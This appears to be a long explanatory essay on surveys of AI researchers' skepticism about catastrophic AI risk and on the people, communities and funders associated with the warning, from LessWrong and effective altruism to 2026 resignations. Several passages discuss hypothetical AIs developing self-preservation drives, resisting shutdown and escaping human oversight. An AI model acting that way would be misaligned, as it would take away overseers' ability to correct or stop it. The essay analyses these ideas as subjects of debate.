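Field took his list of objections from interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Gates presented the standard arguments for AI risk and asked what they thought. Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the top nine into statements for his respondents to rate. The researchers had therefore heard at least a short version of the case before objecting to it, but they were thinking of the AI of early 2022, which was poor at conversation.

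The table shows six of the nine statements. The last three columns give average ratings from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree".

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
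| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. He calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", AI will develop drives of its own and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Which view people held was also related to whether they wanted artificial general intelligence. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement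 about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8.

These are tendencies, and many respondents held parts of both views. More than three-quarters agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, while 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because a researcher can think a risk is exaggerated and still want precautions against it.

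The table also shows that academics and safety researchers gave fairly similar ratings to the claim that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but disagreed much more about whether people could turn such an AI off. Many academics seem inclined to accept that an AI would have reason to resist being corrected or turned off, but doubt that it would succeed. The averages are rough because the sample included so few safety researchers, but the gap on turning the AI off is more than four times the gap on self-preservation.

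### How well researchers know the literature

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Another was *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. An engineer can check ten lines of AI-written code, but not ten million. She might have a second AI search for mistakes and show her only the suspicious parts, but then she has to worry about whether the second AI is reliable. This problem matters for the off switch because people will turn off a misbehaving AI only if they notice the misbehavior.

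In Field's results, 21% of experts said that they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract, which people often quote, says that only 21% had "heard of" the idea, but at least 37% had, plus an unknown number who recognized only the name.

That is still a low figure for a central idea in the case for AI risk. But researchers know surprisingly little outside their own specialties. In the same survey, 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a family of statistical models that appears in machine learning textbooks, or had only heard of them, and safety researchers knew them less well than others did. A gap in vocabulary doesn't by itself disqualify the skeptics, just as this one doesn't make safety researchers unqualified to discuss AI.

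### Does unfamiliarity make researchers skeptical?

Field thinks skepticism among experts may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. His best evidence is that 15% of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Likewise, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

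These percentages come from small numbers of people. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well enough to count, so the 15% is about four people. Some of the 25 were safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the off-switch statement. If there were eight of them in this group and none agreed, excluding them would raise the 15% to almost a quarter, and chance could easily produce the remaining gap.

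Most of the safety researchers had come through one program, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey and had Field as a fellow. People apply to such a program because they already worry about AI risk, and they learn the terms there. Their answers would produce a correlation between knowing the terms and worrying even if the terms had never changed anyone's mind. Researchers outside the fellowship who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the terms.

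Even taken at face value, the link between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field calls the relationship strong in his conclusion, but his figures don't support that.

Field also tested whether reading about AI could change people's minds, by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. This is a better test because random assignment keeps what people had read beforehand from skewing the comparison. Three of the texts were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern afterwards,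 but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings were not clearly more persuasive than the *Wired* article.

This is some evidence against the unfamiliarity hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes is also too short to learn a research literature. Field suggests that experts have settled views of what AI is and interpret new material through them. That would also explain why newcomers at the Harvard talk changed their views so much more than the experts there.

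AI Impacts has a larger and less ambiguous result. In its 2023 survey, it asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little", for instance because they couldn't remember thinking about it, and others "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times. The median researcher in these two groups put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, the same as the median for the whole sample.

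AI Impacts made the comparison to show that worried volunteers hadn't pushed up its headline figure, but it is also strong evidence against the idea that researchers dismiss the risk because they have never considered it. If they did, those who had thought about it least should have given lower estimates. The result could mislead in two ways. People often choose a round number like five percent when they are unsure, so equal medians could hide real differences. Thinking about AI may also polarize people without shifting the middle opinion, as information about nanotechnology did.

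### What the informed skeptics argue

Researchers who dismiss the risk often argue that today's methods won't produce the kind of AI that the warnings describe. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. In 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and Field still described LeCun's estimate as effectively zero in 2025. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models have broad understanding but lack the reasoning "required to synthesise new knowledge".

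The last claim was defensible at the time but is now false, since AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The broader argument is harder to refute, because a system might prove theorems and still be poor at running a long project in the physical world. But if current methods do fall short, that would mainly delay the risk, since someone may invent better ones. LeCun himself has long argued for building AI on different principles.

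In the London survey, 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was more likely to worry about hype, at 10% against 2%. But the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing that powerful AI is coming doesn't reliably make people cautious.

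Other skeptics doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. In this scenario, an AI good enough to do AI research builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and AI is soon far more capable than people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the research, sets out the skeptics' case in three parts and says their case includes some of the strongest formal results in the field.

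- A model that trains on its own output with no outside check gets worse, because its mistakes become part of the next round's lessons.
- An outside check, such as a program that verifies proofs, can prevent this. But progress may still run into limits on computing power and the speed of physical experiments.
- Running a research program takes taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, and current systems lack it.

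The recent successes in mathematics don't settle the point about taste, because people had already posed those problems and decided that they mattered. The review cautions, however, that none of these results limits what AI can do to speed up research that people direct, which may be how the leading companies work today. If the argument is right, a sudden takeoff is less likely and people would have more time to notice trouble, but the argument doesn't show that they would use that time well.

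Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on claims about what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. O'Donovan and colleagues think that most researchers see AI in roughly this way, since nearly a quarter of the answers in their survey concerned how people use or misuse it. That reads a lot into those answers, because a researcher can worry about misuse in the near term and other dangers in the longer term. The weak point in the comparison with electricity is that AI can write software and pursue goals. The comparison may still hold if AI agents remain easy to supervise, so the dispute again depends on whether people can oversee AI and shut it off.

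Skeptics also object that people who estimate the chance of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling", a complaint quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI Impacts largely agrees. It sees little reason to think researchers' forecasts are very reliable, but defends them as a rough guide for decisions that somebody has to make anyway. The complaint applies to an estimate of "effectively zero" as much as to one of 20% if nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk.

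Skeptics have had authoritative support for their view of what AI can do at present. Axios reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Not every expert still finds this reassuring. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

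Habit may also make academics reluctant to consider the risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where academics disliked hearing others speculate about the future. Their field had earned a bad name by promising too much and had gone through "AI winters" as a result, so it had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. That preference is sensible given the field's history, but it can lead researchers to avoid a question without having found a fault in the argument.

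The rule has loosened since, because researchers now struggle to name a task that AI surely won't be able to do soon. When asked, some of the author's colleagues say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they otherwise seem to live as before.

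## How did the warning come to be linked with particular people and online communities?

The first people to make AI risk their life's work were futurists who met on the internet in the 1990s, and many journalists still treat the warning as theirs. The idea is older. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as they could control it. Neither man started a movement, and the people who later did brought their own habits, friends and donors with them. Some of the resulting associations are based on verifiable ties through money, jobs and shared forums, while others are based on little more than resemblance.

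### From mailing lists to LessWrong

Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list discussed life extension, space colonies and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The subscribers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student. Most of them, including Yudkowsky, looked forward to superintelligent AI. When he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to build it as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that it would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed its purpose to match.

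In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. It grew out of several hundred of his essays on probability, evidence and common mistakes, which he wrote partly because he thought people reasoned too badly to follow the argument about AI. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter story in which Harry applies the scientific method. Duncan (2026) calls the story a recruiting pipeline in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long and hostile essay on the rationalists. The story did bring in many readers, but a good number came for the puzzles and never took much interest in AI.

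Rationalists describe themselves as people who are trying to be less wrong. Outsiders have often called them a cult, and some of their customs make that easy. Duncan describes their Secular Solstice of December 2025, when nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for songs and readings about humanity's past and possible end. A choir sang, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. Raymond Arnold, who invented the ceremony and helps run LessWrong, has described himself as a kind of "village priest", so the likeness to a religion is partly deliberate. But these customs have no bearing on whether the rationalists are right about AI risk.

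Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives a friendlier view in *Book Review*, a 2019 blog post about the journalist Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had kept his distance, because he thought climate change far more urgent and found parts of the rationalist community cultish. He drew closer for four reasons. Rationalists had stood by him during a bitter public row over a comment he wrote about feminism, he admired the blogger Scott Alexander, AI was advancing quickly, and people worried about AI risk had begun to publish research that interested him. One of his readers correctly objected that two of these reasons had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Liking the people who make a claim can warm others to it, just as disliking them can lead others to reject it.

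Aaronson also passes on Chivers's explanation of how the rationalists got a bad reputation on the left. Misogynists and white nationalists gathered on rationalist forums because people there would debate them politely instead of banning them, and critics could quote what was posted. Their presence does not show that the rationalists shared their views. Many rationalists favored open borders and large-scale aid to poor countries, and Yudkowsky and Alexander both condemned Donald Trump.

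### Roko's basilisk

The episode that did most to make LessWrong look absurd began in July 2010, when a user called Roko imagined a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible and therefore wishes it had been built sooner. Such an AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Although the punishment would come too late to change what they did, Roko reasoned that people who foresaw it might help out of fear, so the AI might have reason to be the kind that punishes. Anyone who read the post would then know about the threat and become a target. Readers named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical reptile whose gaze kills.

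The argument has several flaws. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone takes effort and gains nothing. The AI would follow through only if it used an unusual decision theory, under which an agent should sometimes stick to a policy because others could have predicted it. People in 2010 would also have had to predict the AI's behavior in detail, which nobody can do. And a person who ignores such threats as a matter of policy gives the AI no reason to make them.

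Yudkowsky deleted the post, called Roko an idiot and banned the topic for about five years, which made it famous. He later explained that he had never thought the argument was correct, but was angry that Roko had published an idea that he himself believed would harm whoever read it. In 2014, *Slate* introduced the story to a wide audience as the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and in 2018 gossip columnists reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had got together over a pun on it.

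The post and the ban are documented, and a few readers reported real distress. There is much less evidence for the popular claim that rationalists as a group live in fear of a vengeful, godlike AI. The basilisk is also not part of the usual case for AI risk, which is about machines that are indifferent to people, whereas Roko imagined a benevolent machine that punishes people for not having helped create it.

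### A philosopher and a billionaire

By 2014 Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, he argued that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so we shouldn't assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind. The book had footnotes, an Oxford professor's name on the cover and none of LessWrong's slang. A commenter on Aaronson's post calls it decisive in making AI risk a mainstream concern.

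In August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning to the BBC in December, and Bill Gates said in January that he was concerned too. Specialists noticed that none of the three men worked on AI. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with support from technology companies, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse.

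At the start of 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety, and at the end of the year he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI. They presented it as the safer alternative to leaving the technology to Google. The launch has complicated the advocates' image ever since, because to anyone who doubted that claim, Musk was now warning about AI while paying people to build it.

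### The effective altruists arrive

Effective altruism began around 2010, when a group of Oxford philosophers and their friends urged people to give a tenth of their income to the charities that did the most good per dollar. At first, those were mostly charities that provided malaria nets and deworming pills. Many in the group were also persuaded by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because extinction would rule out every future generation, they came to rank AI risk near the top of their priorities.

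Dylan Matthews of *Vox* left a big effective altruism conference at Google in August 2015 worried about the change. He liked the movement and has written sympathetically about it before and since, which made his criticism harder to dismiss. Attendees told him that preventing extinction mattered so much that even a minute chance of success would justify the effort. Matthews answered that nobody can tell a one-in-a-quadrillion chance from one many times smaller, so such calculations could justify anything. He also thought it suspicious that a group of computer science graduates had concluded that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

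Effective altruists replied that the argument didn't depend on tiny probabilities, because they thought the chance of doing some good was much larger. On the charge of self-interest, they complained that critics called people worried about AI ignorant if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. That is a fair complaint about critics in general, but Matthews had identified a real danger, because a group of similar people can easily talk one another into overrating what they happen to be good at.

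The movement's money created ties that are easy to document. Its largest funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give largely through Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds a good deal of safety research, invested in Anthropic, so they own part of a business that sells the technology their grantees warn about. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), both men would say that they invested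 to help steer a more responsible company.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous success. When he was a student, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founding philosophers, suggested to him that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. By early 2022, his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him one of the richest people under 30. His FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, and AI risk was one of its priorities. FTX money also bought a stake of roughly $500 million in Anthropic.

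FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers discovered that billions of dollars of their deposits were missing. The staff of the Future Fund resigned as the company fell apart. MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed his principles and his friends. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

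Critics went further and blamed the philosophy. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues used the vast number of future lives at stake as an excuse to harm people now. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, gave some evidence for this when she testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with his utilitarian ethics. But effective altruist leaders had argued for years that people shouldn't do serious harm for the greater good, and Goertzel adds that it would be unfair to blame the whole movement for one man's crimes.

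FTX had a financial tie to AI risk advocacy. Its bankruptcy lawyers later sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the center had received in 2022. In spring 2023, the center published the statement on extinction.

### Scientists and company heads sign

Two open letters in 2023 linked the warning with different people. In March, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Elon Musk signed the letter. Reporters soon pointed out that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and it emerged that he had registered his own AI company earlier in March.

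Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. When a reporter asked about this at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed.

It was harder to ridicule Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award with Bengio. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and that he put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers in universities and company laboratories, so nobody could plausibly say that they owed their reputations to LessWrong.

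They both signed the statement on extinction later that month, and so did people building the systems, including Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Jacobs (2023) reports that Altman told *Time* he was "very optimistic, and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". Critics who had called the advocates amateurs now complained that companies were frightening people to make their products look powerful or to win rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

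In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within days when nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organizations, and many commentators described the affair as a failed coup by the movement. They were largely guessing at the motive. The board had said only that Altman wasn't consistently candid, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for those few days, said that the directors hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

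### The TESCREAL critique

Meanwhile, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had given everyone involved a single name, TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for that magazine. Gebru had already accused the March letter of ignoring harms that AI was causing at the time, and Torres had once been a longtermist.

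In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the race for artificial general intelligence are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that tradition's prejudices survive in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

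Some of these links are documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom, who later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, sent the Extropians email list a message in 1996 that contained a racial slur and the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. When the message resurfaced in January 2023, he called it disgusting and apologized, but many readers thought the apology was evasive about the claim itself.

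James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two defenders of transhumanism on the political left, compared the critique to a conspiracy theory. They complained that it joins people of very different politics and leaves out transhumanism's left-wing ancestors. The critique also groups people who want to build superintelligence with people who want to ban it. Goertzel, for example, has documented ties to several parts of the bundle: Gebru and Torres treat him as the main modern representative of cosmism, and he was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute. But he has also spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, and he calls the effective altruists' beliefs "unpleasantly weird".

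Donors can be just as misleading. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, but his money is poor evidence of what anyone there believes. He also backed Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to do away with democracy, and critics often mention the two ties together. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay with a summary, notes both, but adds that Thiel has since counted Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates among the "legion of the Antichrist".

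Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the movement's origins, they haven't shown that advanced AI would be safe, and they don't claim that it would be. They and Yudkowsky both oppose building artificial general intelligence, though for quite different reasons.

### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, bloggers used "doomer" for people who expected oil to run out and civilization to collapse. During 2023 it became the usual insult for anyone worried about AI risk, especially among technology investors and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. Journalists then adopted it as a convenient label, and by September 2026 it appeared in headlines across the political range. Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column on a conservative site, listed "AI doomerism" among current psychological operations, and Gizmodo used a variant of the word in its headline *AI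 Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

Most people whom others call "doomers" prefer to say that they work on AI safety. A few online have adopted the term "notkilleveryoneism", mocking companies that use "safety" to mean stopping a chatbot from swearing. "Doomer" is too broad a label, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20% and so thinks we will probably be fine. It would also cover Amodei, whose company builds some of the most capable AI in the world. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

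The advocates have also spent money on their image. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety through a program started the year before, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the creators mostly post about other things, and some of the videos stick to milder topics, such as how fast AI is improving. A viewer who later learns who paid may feel misled, even if the video was accurate.

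### The Zizians

In January 2025, an attacker stabbed an elderly landlord, Curtis Lind, to death in California, and three days later a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, died in a shootout in Vermont. Investigators connected both deaths to a small group that reporters called the Zizians, after a blogger known as Ziz. Newspapers around the world covered the story because it involved murder, a fugitive leader and, as Duncan mentions, a period of living on tugboats.

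The group had real ties to the rationalists. Ziz had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI risk and had attended workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, which shared people and offices with MIRI. Other members had met through the same circles. The group also adapted rationalist ideas, notably from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, and concluded that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences.

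The split, though, was years old by 2025. In 2019, police arrested Ziz and three others who had come in masks to protest at a reunion held by the center, which they accused of various wrongs. Rationalists banned members of the group from events and posted warnings about them online well before the killings of 2025. Long reports in *Wired* and *The Guardian* also covered this history, but *The Guardian*'s headline mentioned the six deaths alongside a wish to save people from "a dark AI future".

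None of the victims had anything to do with AI. They were Lind, Maland, the parents of one member, and two members of the group. Lind shot one of those two members in 2022 while several people were attacking him, and the other died in the Vermont shootout. Duncan accurately writes that members "have been linked to six deaths". Huxiu's summary of the same essay gives Chinese readers a much simpler story, in which the sect's theory comes directly from rationalist teaching and has led to at least six killings.

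Later cases of violence, or feared violence, were more closely connected with AI risk. In late 2025, Futurism relayed a report in *The Atlantic* that a founder of the protest group Stop AI had gone missing after breaking with it and assaulting its leader. Callers had warned San Francisco police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI. In 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. The suspect had written online about AI and human extinction. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he had been active in the online community of PauseAI, which condemned the attack and said he had no formal role in the group.

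The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames such violence on the movement's predictions. A person who sincerely expects everyone to die soon may decide that ordinary rules no longer apply, but nearly everyone who expects this has stayed peaceful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever, held in London in February 2026, where about 300 people walked from one company's office to the next.

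### A bestseller with an unwelcome title

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They wrote it for people who had never heard of LessWrong, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. The publisher had collected praise from people well outside the communities usually concerned with AI risk, including the actor Stephen Fry and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

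Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found the argument clear and its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, called its authors useful idiots, arguing that talk of godlike machines flatters the companies that promise to build them. Marche's complaint is about the book's manner and Becker's is about whom its warning serves, so a reader could accept both without knowing whether the argument is sound.

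Some of the most detailed objections to the book's argument came from people who also take AI risk seriously. Clara Collier reviewed it critically in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, and MacAskill wrote that its case for near-certain doom was weak. These reviews are evidence against the view that rationalists and effective altruists are a sect repeating one man's prophecy.

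### The insiders of September 2026

A year later, the most prominent warning about AI came from a little-known researcher, Jacob Coxon. On September 8, 2026, Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his charge that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), he also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose milder words in public.

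Anthropic's own staff backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team and used to work at MIRI, agreed that he and his colleagues really believe this. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* also reports Hubinger's view that the risk from current models is low, which many retellings left out.

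Lichtenberg points out that little of this was new. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government support in "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon was junior to several of these people, but his post passed 100 million views.

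Lichtenberg suggests the timing was right because Americans had turned against data centers that year. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more credible than Sharma.

Skeptics asked who was behind the warning. Musk called the affair a "psy op". Parker Thayer, a researcher who tracks political funding, argued that it was the start of a well-funded campaign to win support for Democrats' plans to regulate AI. According to Ough, Thayer found that accounts belonging to people worried about AI risk had spread the post in its first minutes, and that some of these people got money from Moskovitz's and Tallinn's networks. The funding ties exist, but the early sharing is weaker evidence of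 a campaign, since people who worry about AI risk would be the first to share a warning about it whether or not anyone had asked them to.

Coxon's background was less ordinary than the first reports implied. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, although a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". Goertzel adds that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel got the figure second-hand and calls it "online gossip". If Goertzel is right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he trained a large model. That counts against the story of an engineer who was frightened by what he saw at work, but it isn't evidence that anyone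 staged his resignation.

Others suspected marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to stir fear. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI. In the same interview, he called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

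Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was equally unimpressed. He said that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

But some of the insiders don't fit the picture of a single network. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. SmarterArticles reports that Altman and Hassabis backed him, as did Musk, who wrote "Dario is right" only days after talking about a psy op.

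## Does it matter to the public who gives the warning?

Hardly any Americans know what effective altruism is, so dislike of effective altruists can't explain most public skepticism about AI risk. But nearly all Americans know of Elon Musk, and almost half dislike him, so a warning from him could put people off. It is hard to say whether it does, because researchers have rarely given people the same warning under different names. The nearest tests suggest that the content of a message about AI matters much more than its source.

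### How many people have heard of effective altruism?

The best data come from Pulse, a survey in which Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 which terms, organizations and people they had heard of. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. People often think they recognize a phrase when they only recognize the words in it, so Rethink Priorities also included a made-up term, "globally neutral advocacy", which eight percent claimed to have heard of.

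People who picked effective altruism and said they understood it then had to explain it. Rethink Priorities accepted an explanation if it clearly mentioned either a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or a person or scandal connected with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. By this standard, about 1% of adults knew of effective altruism. Allowing vaguer explanations raised the figure to between 1% and 2%. Only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to have heard of the invented term.

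The movement's thinkers were just as obscure. About as many people recognized Nick Bostrom or William MacAskill as claimed to recognize a fake name on the list, which was one or two percent. More people recognized Sam Harris, a podcaster who has promoted effective altruism (12%), Sam Altman (18%) and Sam Bankman-Fried (20%). But at most a tenth of the people who had heard of Bankman-Fried could also have explained effective altruism, so most of them probably knew him only from a cryptocurrency scandal.

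Of the few who knew about effective altruism, between 65% and 70% viewed it positively and between 20% and 28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The scandal may well have lowered their opinion. However, 1% of the sample is only 50 or 60 people, and those who follow financial news may have liked the movement less even before FTX collapsed.

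Rethink Priorities gave everyone else a short description of effective altruism, which mentioned charities working on poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but half of them liked the idea. A critic would have written a less flattering description and found less support. Even so, the result suggests that most people have no existing hostility toward effective altruists that a warning about AI could trigger.

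### The company heads are better known

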